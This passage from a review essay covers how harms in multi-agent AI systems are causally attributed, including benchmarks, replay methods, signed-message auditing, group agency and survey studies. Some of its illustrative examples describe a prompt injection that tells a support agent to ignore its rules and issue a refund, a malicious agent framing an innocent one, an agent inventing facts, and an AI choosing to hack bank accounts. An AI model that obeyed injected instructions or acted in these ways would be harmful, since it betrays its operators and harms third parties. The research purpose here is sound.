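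With three agents, the threshold is 2/3. If Λ is 0.8, each share is at most 0.2, so the three shares add up to at most 0.6. The remaining 0.4 of the responsibility can't go to anyone.

Tibebu and Shemtaga work through two examples, a hospital and a trading firm, with assumed levels of autonomy. Both fall below the threshold, at 0.175 and 0.621, and the trading firm passes it only when they raise its autonomy to 0.70. They also generated 3,000 random systems and found a gap in every system above the threshold and none below it. This result follows from their formula for the gap, 1 − n(1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ is above 1 − 1/n. They acknowledge that the experiments test only the model's internal consistency.

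Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that more transparency or auditing can't close the gap while autonomy stays the same. But making an agent's beliefs easier for its supervisor to follow lowers the agent's autonomy by their measure. If Λ is 0.8 because an agent always acts outside its supervisor's approval and has beliefs that are 80% independent, reducing that independence to 60% brings the group below the threshold. They accept this, but count it as a reduction in autonomy, not as better oversight.

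### An outcome anyone could predict

The whole result depends on the lemma that limits each agent's probability to 1 − Λ. In the main text, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that an agent in the loop has little information about the outcome because it can't observe the other agents' beliefs. Its information is at most 1 − Λ times the total uncertainty about the outcome. They then conclude that the probability the agent assigns to the outcome is also at most 1 − Λ.

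That doesn't follow. If an outcome happens 90% of the time, an agent that knows nothing about the particular occasion can still give it a probability of 0.9. With Λ at 0.8, the lemma limits this agent to 0.2. Once we correct the limit to 0.9, three agents can take 1/3 each, and if each has some effect on the outcome, all four axioms hold.

The appendix contains the missing term. In its proof of a simpler version of the lemma, which concerns two agents, it gives a limit of the form

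κᵢ ≤ P(o) + √(I/2)

where P(o) is the base rate of the outcome and I is the agent's causal information about it. With a base rate of 0.9 and no information, this allows a probability of 0.9. The appendix then combines the limit with the assumptions about autonomy and arrives at 1 − Λ, with no explanation of what happened to P(o).

The appendix argues for the full lemma differently, from how accurately one agent can predict another's action. This argument has the same problem, since an agent whose beliefs are entirely its own may still do the same thing nine times out of ten. Predicting an outcome also does not always require predicting the actions. Anyone who knows the copying rule in variant D can be sure that a platform will fall without knowing which one the first robot will choose.

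The step also fails when the base rate is low, because information is an average over many occasions. For example, if an outcome has a probability of 0.5, an agent that learns the result in advance one time in five, and otherwise learns nothing, has 20% of the possible information. This is exactly what the lemma allows when Λ is 0.8. But whenever the agent learns that the outcome will happen, it assigns that outcome a probability of 1.

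Tibebu and Shemtaga do not address the base rate. They show that small departures from their model of how agents choose actions would shift the threshold only slightly, and they offer a more general condition to replace that model. Both arguments still rely on the same step from limited information to low probability. The base rate is also a problem for another of their assumptions, that an agent must have some effect on any outcome to which it assigns a probability above zero. Under this assumption, a bystander who knows that something usually happens must be helping to cause it. They suggest relaxing the assumption for agents that only monitor.

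### Whether the shares must come to one

Even if the lemma were sound, the theorem would need completeness, which many measures of causation lack. Degrees of responsibility add up to 3 in variant A. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the NESS test as treating shares as a full division of causal responsibility, but the test only classifies each of the four crates in variant B as a cause, without assigning shares. They also cite joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each defendant liable for all of an indivisible harm. That rule ensures that someone covers the loss, but the defendants' liabilities add up to more than 1.

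They reply that weakening completeness does not escape the theorem. If the shares need only reach some fraction γ of the total, the threshold becomes 1 − γ/n. With three agents and γ at one half, it rises from 0.67 to 0.83, so the group with an autonomy of 0.8 no longer has a problem, but a group above the new threshold still would. They defend requiring the full total because a framework that leaves responsibility unassigned looks the same as one that has failed to find the responsible parties. This is a good reason for a compensation scheme to cover the whole loss, but a weaker reason to think that causation itself comes in parts that add up to one.

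However, they also prove that in some feedback loops the agents' individual causal effects don't add up to the total effect. In their example, three agents in a loop each pass on a fraction of any change they receive. If each passes on half, a change returns to the first agent at one eighth of its size, then goes round again. The repeated circuits add a total of 1/7 of the original change, and this extra amount belongs to the loop rather than to any one agent.

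Even without a feedback loop, individual effects may not add up to the total effect. In variant A, removing any one crate prevents the collapse, so three individual effects of 1 add up to 3. In variant B, removing any one crate changes nothing, so four effects of 0 add up to 0. Yet the platform collapses once in each case. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility is always fully assignable when there is no feedback loop between humans and AI agents. Variant B has no such loop, but under their axiom of attributability none of its robots can have a share of the responsibility, since no single robot's action changes the probability of a collapse. Overdetermination alone therefore makes their axioms conflict, however autonomous the robots are.

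They propose to solve the problem by assigning responsibility to coalitions of agents as well as to individuals, possibly with an extended form of the Shapley value, and leave the details to a companion paper. This makes sense for variant B, because each pair of crates passes the but-for test even though no single crate does. They also note that the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole had an effect.

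### Whether foresight should limit a share

The foreseeability axiom contributes most to the gap, and it does not belong in a measure of causation. In variant A, each crate adds 40 kg to the load whether or not the robot's designer knew about the 100 kg limit. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility, which ignores what the agent knew, and a separate degree of blame, which depends on it.

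The axiom also gives strange results when only one person is involved. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at someone, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger, and the gun fires and kills the victim. He could have given this outcome a probability of at most 1/6, so his share can't exceed 1/6, and 5/6 of the responsibility for the death is assigned to nobody. The example also casts doubt on the claim that a legitimate assignment always exists below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof of that claim assumes that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1, but for a rare accident they may add up to less.

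They base the axiom on the principle that "ought implies can" and on proportional liability in tort law, under which a defendant pays according to the probability that his action caused the harm. But a court estimates that probability given that the harm has happened, and in the revolver case would put it close to 1. The axiom uses the probability of the harm before it happened, which can be very small for a reckless act.

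Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider replacing the limit on each agent's responsibility with a limit on the group's total, set by what its members could foresee together. They claim that the impossibility still holds, at a higher threshold, because the loop's extra effect is causal and pooling knowledge can't remove it. If so, it is hard to see why foresight should limit the causal shares at all.

The axioms make more sense if read as being about accountability, the word Tibebu and Shemtaga use. Foresight is relevant to blame, but shares of blame don't have to add up to a fixed total, since some accidents are nobody's fault. Compensation has to cover the whole loss, but the law often makes people pay for harm they couldn't foresee. If one set of shares must both reflect foresight and add up to the whole harm, part of the harm can be left unassigned even in a group with no AI agents.

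## How well failures of multi-agent AI systems can be traced

The measures for dividing a harm depend on knowing what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether people or programs can work this out from records of language-model agents. In these tests, the agents have usually only failed at a task, such as looking up a fact, but the causal question is the same as for an injury.

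### The earliest step that would have saved the run

Much of this work builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark (a standard set of test cases) with 184 logs of failed runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58 of the logs come from Magentic-One, a team of agents designed by hand, and the other 126 from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a team for each task. For each log, experts agreed over several rounds on which agent and which step were responsible for the failure.

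They were looking for the *decisive error*. A step qualifies if correcting it, and letting the run unfold from there, would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest. Let τᵢ be the run with step i corrected, and let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. The decisive step is then

i* = min{i : Z(τᵢ) = 0}

This is the but-for test with two additions. The alternative to the agent's action is always a correct action, and only the earliest cause counts as the decisive error. In variant D, the second and third robots' choices of platform pass the but-for test and the first robot's does not, so the second robot's choice is the decisive error.

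Variant C has no decisive error, because none of its crates passes the but-for test. A run can therefore fail without a decisive error, although every log in Who&When is labelled with one. The definition also assumes that agents take turns, so it does not fit variants A and B.

The experts judged from the log what a correction would have done, without rerunning the agents, and the first automated methods did the same. These methods have a language model judge read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly halve it to find the error. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, give the best original results as 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Finding the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may act many times in one log. A judge can therefore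 pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

### Following an error through the log

A log lists steps in order, but it doesn't show which later steps used the result of an earlier one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, reconstruct these links as a causal graph and use it to rank the suspect steps. Liao and colleagues also model how errors spread. They have a language model work through the log in five stages:

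1. Find the step where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Divide the log into subtasks, and link each step to the later steps that used its output.
3. Follow the links back from the visible failure and then forward again, noting where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. Separately, look for loops in which the agents keep trying the same thing without making progress.
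4. Choose up to four suspects, two from the links and two from the loops.
5. Judge whether repairing each suspect step would have saved the run.

Liao and colleagues call the last stage counterfactual verification, but the model only estimates what a repair would have done, without rerunning anything.

Another approach is to train a small model for the job, as in *AgenTracer*. Its training data consists of failed runs that the researchers labelled by planting errors and by replaying runs with a step changed. Liao and colleagues report these scores on Who&When, in per cent:

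| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Judge that reads the whole log | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Small trained model | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| Causal graph | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| Model of how errors spread | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Tracking how information moved between steps helps find the step that caused a failure. On the CaptainAgent logs, a judge that read the whole log without such tracking found that step less often than random choice would. When Liao and colleagues removed the search along the links between steps from their method, it found the right step in only one of the 58 Magentic-One logs.

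The gap between the two best methods is much less certain. On the Magentic-One logs, their scores of 32.8% and 29.3% differ by only two logs, 19 against 17. Scores for a single method also vary a lot with the set-up. The figures Liao and colleagues list for the judge that repeatedly halves the log work out at about 14% of steps over all 184 logs, while Du and Chen got 33.7% from it with a different model. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so those results may not show what current models can do.

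### Logs that leave out what the agents read

The Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems, one of them a single coding agent. It includes the agents' inputs, along with setup details and a runnable copy of each system.

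The best method that used only these records identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and set-up details, its scores fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system raised step accuracy to 33.3%. In all these tests, the method was given the correct answer to the task. An investigator may not have that answer, and without it the version with reruns identified 27.6% of steps.

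These scores aren't directly comparable with those on Who&When, because the labels follow a different rule. Chen and colleagues label the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and they treat an error as recoverable while another agent still has the job of catching it. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later. In TraceElephant the label goes to the verifier, but under the rule in Who&When it goes to the agent that invented the fact, because correcting that step would also have saved the run.

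Both steps are but-for causes, so the two benchmarks disagree only about which one to name. A trace doesn't show which of the two conventions will be used to score a method's answer.

### Choosing again and running on

Researchers can also test a suspect step by rerunning it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. To find out which step caused the refund, Shah's program does the following:

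1. Go back to one step, with the instructions and message history that the agent had at that point. All its earlier actions stay as they were.
2. Have the same model choose again. The choice may differ, because language models select their output partly at random.
3. Let the run continue to the end, and record whether the outcome is bad.
4. Repeat this many times to estimate how often the outcome is bad.
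5. Compare that frequency with the outcome of the original run, and do the same for every other step.

If letting the agent choose again at the decision often prevents the refund, but letting it choose again after the decision never does, then the failure came from the decision, and the action that issued the refund only carried it out.

If the agent would make the same wrong choice every time, having it choose again changes nothing, even though a correct choice would have prevented the harm. Shah's program can therefore also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the message history or switch to another model.

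Each rerun also makes all the later choices again, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose a run has three steps and fails because of the second, the only one that matters, which goes wrong 60% of the time. Rerunning from either the first or the second step gives a bad outcome 60% of the time, because both reruns make the second choice again. The first step therefore appears to matter as much as the second. Rerunning from the third step gives a bad outcome every time, because the error in the second step is kept.

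Shah solves this by picking the latest step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference, which he calls the point of commitment. In this example, it is the second step. Who&When does the opposite and names the earliest step at which a different choice would have saved the run. Shah's result also depends on the number of reruns. If choosing again at the third step had a small chance of rescuing the run, a few reruns might miss an effect that a few thousand would detect, so more reruns could move the point of commitment to a later step.

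The rule works badly when a failure requires two errors together. In one of Shah's tests, the figures imply that each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time, and the outcome is bad only if both do. Both went wrong in the original run. Rerunning from the first step redoes both and gives a bad outcome 9% of the time. Rerunning from the second leaves the first error in place, so the outcome is bad 30% of the time. These reductions of 91 and 70 percentage points add up to far more than the 91 points that redoing both steps achieves. The rule would name only the second step, whereas a version based on the Shapley value gave the two steps almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45.

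Shah tested the method only on small artificial models whose causes he knew, and his demonstrations use simulated tools. Repeating a real refund dozens of times would cause new harm.

### Whether the rerun is the same run

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the situation the agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with saved copies of 24 states from an agent benchmark. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions, and the tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state matched each other in all 24 cases, but differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

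The saved states didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position as well, every copy matched the original. Comparing copies with each other would not have revealed the error, because they all shared it. Neither would checking only the final result of the task, which was the same in every case. The experiment can't show how much such differences matter when a language model chooses the actions.

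Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure to rerun the agent with that history changed, or to use a method that others have checked this way. They also want a measurement of how often restored runs agree with the original. No such measurement is reported for any of the rerunning methods they reviewed.

Changing the history alone may not be enough. In the case of the invented contact list, the other agents concluded from Claude Sonnet's empty file that the list existed. If an investigator corrected the agents' messages but left the file in the shared folder, the rerun would test a situation that could not have arisen. Errors that remain in the agents' surroundings can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test called ChainSWE, in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started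 from correct code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier attempts.

### Experts who mark different steps

A low score on Who&When is evidence against a method only if the label is right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experienced AI engineers marked every step that led to failure in each of 289 logs. All three marked the same step in 16.2% of cases, two did in 27.8%, and only one marked the step in 56.1%. In one example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first and another thought it acceptable to start by writing code, so they blamed different steps.

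In and colleagues conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because the benchmarks allow only one answer, not because the models are weak. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model marked them, and scored how closely this ranking matched the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from Magentic-One and 0.79 on the shorter logs from CaptainAgent, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

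They are right that many failures have no unique cause. But part of the disagreement comes from the question they asked. They didn't ask the experts for the earliest decisive error, and they deliberately gave no guidance on what a correct run would look like. Two experts can mark different but-for causes of the same failure without contradicting each other.

Agreement was higher when the question was narrower. Before any discussion, TraceElephant's annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent responsible and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On a similar scale, *Verifying the Verifiers* reports 0.929 among people classifying failures on a software-engineering benchmark. Classifying a failure is easier than locating it, though, because it doesn't require picking one step out of dozens.

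Some failures have a single origin. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), language models had to calculate an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through a long series of tool calls. Because the correct value is known at every step, the researchers could trace each failed run to one original error. An open-ended research task has no correct value to check each step against, because many different sequences of steps could lead to the answer.

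Reruns suggest that some labels are wrong even when the question is clear. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted two coding agents from successive points in their failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. They also asked four advanced language models to act as judges and mark the first mistake. Judges from different model families chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases. For 66% of the labels, the estimated chance of success did not drop at the marked step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. One of the two newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, and the other found them in all 10.

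A step can still be a cause without such a drop if the agent was bound to make that mistake in its situation. But this doesn't justify judges finding mistakes in nearly every successful run. They seem to flag things that look wrong without being able to tell whether those things affected the outcome.

Human labels may have the same weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examined 95 published failures of multi-agent systems, with AI tools helping to annotate them. Errors often occurred before the step that people had labelled decisive. In most runs, the log already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. Such a failure has at least two causes, the original error and the later neglect of the evidence. Better methods may find both, but choosing between them requires a convention.

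So the low scores reflect both weak methods and an ambiguous question. Changing the scoring can remove the penalty for naming a different real cause, but a judge that names a step which made no difference would still be wrong.

### Signed messages and graded verdicts

Du and Chen designed Audita for cases where companies may dispute the log as well as the cause. In Audita, every message between agents includes its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect the author commits to bringing about. At regular intervals, the system seals the messages with a joint digital fingerprint so that anyone can detect later changes.

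Attribution then begins by testing whether each command's promised effect happened and contributed to the outcome. In variant C, the promised effect of the fourth robot's command would be a crate on a standing platform. The crate landed on wreckage, so the test rules out the command as a cause before anyone considers what would otherwise have happened. The test applies the idea of causation as production.

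Audita applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining commands. It also covers omissions, such as an agent's failure to send a stop command it had a duty to send. Audita gives each cause a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the sum of the number of events in the cause and the number of facts held fixed. In variant B, this again gives each robot 1/2. Audita includes a cause in the verdict only after a rerun confirms it.

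For each agent, the verdict covers what duties it had, whether it breached them, how far, if at all, it caused the outcome, and how serious the harm was. Breach and causation are separate findings, so an agent can be responsible for either one without the other. If part of the record is missing, the degree of responsibility is given as a range.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems, and planted some errors. Three models solved each problem, and a fourth, the aggregator, had a duty to combine their answers correctly. In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the aggregator were responsible, so any method that identifies only one culprit would have missed the other. The total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility was 0.589 for a language-model judge, 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.159 for the version of Audita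 that had no access to the correct answers.

Much of that advantage depends on how Du and Chen defined the true degrees. They count an agent as responsible only if it breached a duty, and Audita is the only method in the comparison that checks duties. Without this check, Audita's error rose to 0.408, the same as that of a method that tests one step at a time.

They also created CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 public accident records. It includes surplus causes, preemption and omissions. Audita's error was zero on all five types of accident, while the judges averaged between 0.30 and 0.34. CulpaBench's correct answers are based on the same theory of responsibility as Audita, so the perfect score shows that the program calculates correctly but doesn't test whether the theory is right.

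Two of the comparisons don't depend much on that theory. The first involves two types of accident with identical command records, but in one type a locked-out machine never carried out the second command. Anyone who reads only those records must give the same answer for both types and be wrong about one. The second involves 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita identified no culprit in any of them, whereas language-model judges named one every time, even though they could answer "NONE".

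### What Audita has to assume

Du and Chen prove guarantees for Audita that hold only if investigators can rerun every component exactly. This is possible for models that an organisation runs itself under strict conditions, but usually not for models it reaches through another company's service, where reruns give only statistical support. The logs in Who&When can't be rerun at all. A reduced version of Audita found 40.8% of the responsible agents and 32.1% of the responsible steps in those logs, about as well as ordinary judges.

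Another assumption is that all influence between agents passes through the recorded messages. The empty file in the shared folder breaks this assumption, because it misled the other agents without any message. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, although it never assigned too much to anyone.

Finally, each agent's signing key must be safe from theft. A signature then shows who sent a message, even when the sender is malicious.

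A malicious agent with its own valid key can still distort the causal finding without forging anything. For example, it could overload a platform only if another agent sends a routine status report. When the other agent follows its rules and sends the report, the platform collapses. The platform would not have collapsed without the report, so the report is a but-for cause. In 600 simulated incidents built on this and a related trick, the rule-following agent's degree of responsibility always rose to 1, but Audita never classified it as culpable, because it had breached no duty.

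An investigator who published only the causal finding would make the innocent agent look fully responsible. A report therefore needs separate entries for causation and culpability, and a list of the duties used to decide culpability. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in about 70% of cases.

Even with a good list of duties, a solver can follow every rule, reason consistently and still reach a wrong answer. Du and Chen prove that, where such errors can happen, no standard based only on the record can both clear every solver that followed the rules and catch every solver whose wrong answer caused harm.

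### Planted errors and emergent failures

Most of the large test sets contain planted errors, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then adding one error. This method gives reliable labels for more runs than experts could label. But it also guarantees that each run has a single error to find, and failures that arise from emergent behaviour may not have one.

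Failures are harder to trace when a test has several planted errors. *ASCon* (2026) uses Aegis-Bench, which has over 9,000 runs covering 14 kinds of failure, and each run can have several faulty agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 73.4 out of 100 at identifying the faulty agents but only 10.7 at matching each agent with its kind of error. *POIROT* (2026) introduces BLAME, a benchmark with teams of agents for clinical rehabilitation and financial trading. An answer counts only if it names every faulty agent and no others.

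Even with several errors, each of these runs contains at least one agent that someone made faulty. When two agents block a doorway while each meets its specifications, there is no faulty agent for a trained program or Aryan and colleagues' formula to find. If no duty required either agent to give way, Audita could correctly report both as causes and neither as culpable, but that wouldn't tell anyone what to repair.

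Who&When, TraceElephant and the logs from In and colleagues contain failures that nobody planted, so some may be emergent. But Who&When and TraceElephant label each failure with a single step, and the agents in all three datasets take turns, so failures from simultaneous actions can't occur. CulpaBench includes harms with several sufficient causes, but each pattern was designed in advance.

The loops that Liao and colleagues look for come closest to emergent failure, since agents can get stuck by responding to each other. Loops seem to be common in the CaptainAgent logs, where accuracy in identifying the step responsible for a failure fell from 50.0% to 33.3% when they stopped looking for loops. Their method still attributes each loop to the earliest step that started it or kept it going. Correcting that step may be the best repair if one bad instruction began the loop, but when each agent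 is waiting for the other to change course, adding a rule for breaking deadlocks would be better than correcting either agent's step.

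## Attributing harm to a group, its builders or its operators

When naming a single agent gives an engineer nothing to repair, as with the two agents that blocked a doorway, an investigator could attribute the harm to the group, or to the people who designed or ran it. A court could also decide who pays for the harm without settling exactly who caused what.

### The group as the cause

In variant B, the actions of any two robots pass the but-for test together, although neither robot's action passes it alone. A causal claim can therefore be true of a group but false of each member.

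These pairs are causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, but the definition is less useful for large groups. If any 100 of 700 agents could have carried out an attack, preventing it would mean removing 601, so every set of 601 is equally a cause. Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportionate to its effect gives a more usable answer, namely that at least 100 agents took part.

The robots in variant B are a group only in the sense that someone can list them, but some groups also make decisions. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent in its own right if it forms something like beliefs and aims and acts on them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues apply this account to AI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They suggest that a group of AI agents could do things that no member could do alone, and that its beliefs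 and aims may differ from those of its members.

For example, suppose three agents jointly control a robot that may add a crate to a platform only if the platform can bear the weight and the customer has approved the delivery. The agents vote on each condition separately.

| | The platform can bear it | The customer has approved | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | add the crate |
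| Agent 2 | yes | no | leave it off |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | leave it off |
| Majority | yes | yes | leave it off |

Each condition wins a majority, so the robot adds the crate and the platform collapses. Two of the three agents had concluded that the crate should stay off, so in one sense the decision was the group's.

Treating the group as an agent adds a possible cause of the collapse, but the members' votes are still causes. The crate would have stayed off if agent 1 or agent 2 had judged the platform correctly, or if agent 1 or agent 3 had voted that the customer had not approved. The collapse therefore depended on at least one vote from every agent, even agent 3, which was right about the platform. It also depended on the procedure, because a direct vote on whether to add the crate would have gone two to one against.

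### The analogy with companies

Tomašev and colleagues see a precedent in company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity when many employees contribute to a harm. They conclude that liability for groups of AI agents is tractable, provided that similar legal and technical structures are created for these groups.

The analogy between AI agents and companies is limited in practice because a company has assets and managers and usually still exists when the case comes to court, while AI agents can vanish at the end of a run. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) adds that current law treats an AI system as property, so nobody can sue it. Even for companies, courts had to work out whose state of mind counts as the company's. One approach holds the company liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, and another attributes the intentions of senior officers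 to it.

An older precedent that Mukherjee and Chang mention may fit AI agents better. Slaves had no legal personality in Roman law, but some ran businesses with a fund that their master had set aside. The master was fully liable for what a slave did on his orders. For other business connected with the fund, he was liable only up to the fund's value. The rule made a person who could pay liable for the slave's acts, without treating the slave as a legal person.

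A more serious objection to naming a group is that it can hide who could have acted differently. "The company caused the spill" leaves out the manager who cancelled the inspection. "The four robots caused the collapse" is also misleading in variant C, because the fourth crate landed on wreckage. Company law doesn't require this vagueness, since an employee who negligently injures someone can usually be sued along with the employer. Tomašev and colleagues also want investigators to be able to identify the agents behind each harmful set of actions. A finding about a group is therefore more useful if it also records whether each member contributed and whether a different action by that member would have helped.

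### Choices made before the run

If the designer of the copying robots in variant D had instead programmed each one to use the platform the previous one did not use, one platform would have carried 80 kg and the other 40 kg, and neither would have fallen. The choice of the copying rule over this alternating rule is a but-for cause of the collapse, and it would still be one if the first robot had started on the other platform.

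Philosophers and psychologists call a causal link like this *robust*, meaning that it holds when circumstances vary. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) lists robustness among the factors known to affect which event people pick out as the cause. Robustness is also useful for prevention, because changing a robust cause protects future runs as well as this one. Changing a single robot's choice of platform would not protect future runs. In a chain of five copying robots, no single choice passes the but-for test, but replacing the rule would still prevent the collapse.

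Causal claims can become less informative as they go back to earlier decisions. The decision to buy the robots is a but-for cause of every accident they have, and also of every successful delivery. A claim that an early decision caused harm is informative only if a realistic alternative would have prevented the harm and kept most of the benefit. The alternating rule is such an alternative, but never building robots usually isn't.

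The relevant choice is much harder to identify when a policy comes from training. The developers of a language model choose its data and what to reward. To test whether one of those choices produced a harmful tendency, they would have to train another model without that choice and compare the two.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn undermine the usual way of tracing responsibility to people. We hold makers and operators responsible because they know and control what a machine will do. But a machine that learns in use can change its own rules. Mukherjee and Chang quote Matthias as saying that its maker "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". When nobody had enough knowledge or control to be fairly held responsible, there is a *responsibility gap*.

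Even if the argument is right, a maker who could not have predicted an injury may still have caused it by building and releasing the machine. The gap casts doubt only on whether causing the injury makes the maker responsible for it.

Fault may not require detailed prediction. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor it will bite but knows that dogs bite, and the law holds owners and keepers accountable for their animals. Similarly, a developer may be at fault for releasing a system whose behaviour nobody could predict. This argument is stronger for familiar kinds of harm than for kinds nobody had thought of. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps, with different causes and remedies. One concerns culpability, and the others concern explaining one's conduct to those affected, answering to the public, and being alert to one's duties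 beforehand.

Mukherjee and Chang accept that there is a gap and believe it widens into an "accountability chasm" when many agents interact. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction and didn't supervise the copying. The developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the agents.

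Their remedy is to treat the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. How it pursues goals stands in for intent, how it predicts consequences stands in for foresight, and its safety features show how much care its makers took. A graph of who and what affected whom helps a court divide culpability among developers, deployers and users. The safety features are the most convincing evidence, since people choose which safeguards to build. The system's pursuit of goals is weaker evidence of intent, because it may have picked up a goal in training that nobody intended. The graph also mixes causal links with evidence of fault, so a court would need to distinguish the two.

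### How people divide causation between humans and AI

Carro and Lagnado studied how ordinary people make these judgments. In five online experiments, participants from the UK and the US read about an AI system, a man called Henry Brown and the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. For each party they rated, from 0 to 100, how far it caused the losses, how blameworthy it was, how well it could have foreseen them, and how likely the losses would have been without it. The first experiment had 50 participants and the others about 160 each, divided among different versions of the story. These are the average ratings for causation in the first four:

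| Experiment and story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Man asks for money, AI decides to hack | 42 | 80 | – |
| 2. Man orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | – |
| 2. Man asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | – |
| 2. AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | – |
| 3. AI orders the hack, man carries it out | 84 | 56 | – |
| 3. AI asks for money, man decides to hack | 93 | 27 | – |
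| 4. Man orders the hack; developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| 4. Man asks for money, AI decides to hack; developer had not tested properly | 38 | 73 | 82 |

When the AI did the hacking, participants' ratings depended heavily on who had chosen that method, but whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. Participants rated a man who hacked on an AI's orders at 84, but an AI that hacked on a man's orders at 62. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse.

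The developer did nothing on the day of the hack, but participants rated it about as high as the man in one story and the AI in the other. The differences were not statistically significant.

Carro and Lagnado also conclude that bringing in the developer lowers the rating of the human user but not that of the AI. The evidence for this is weak, because they compare the user's rating of 38 in the fourth experiment, which includes the developer, with his 51 in the second, where the story has an extra paragraph about his political ambitions. The first experiment's story lacks that paragraph, as the fourth's does, and the user's rating in the first was 42. The drop from 42 to 38 is small compared with how widely the answers varied. In the fourth story, the user also goes shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised, which might be expected to raise his rating.

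In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the tool scored 78, the language model 69 and the man 25. The man's score was down from 42, although he did the same thing in both stories. Describing the software in more detail apparently made him look less like a cause.

These ratings measure something besides dependence. When the man ordered the hack and the developer had ignored a warning, participants rated the likelihood that the losses would have happened without him at 59 out of 100, compared with 24 without the AI and 29 without the developer. A but-for test would therefore rank him as the least causal of the three, but participants gave him the highest causation rating. Carro and Lagnado point to intention and autonomy as explanations. People also do not seem to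 divide a fixed total of causation among the parties, since the ratings in the last row of the table add up to 193.

Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people remained willing to see humans as causes even when the AI took the lead. But Matthias's question was whether it would be *fair* to hold someone responsible, and a survey can't settle that. The experiments are more helpful for predicting how a jury might react, though even that use is limited because they used variations on one fictional crime in which the facts were certain.

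### The attack on Hugging Face

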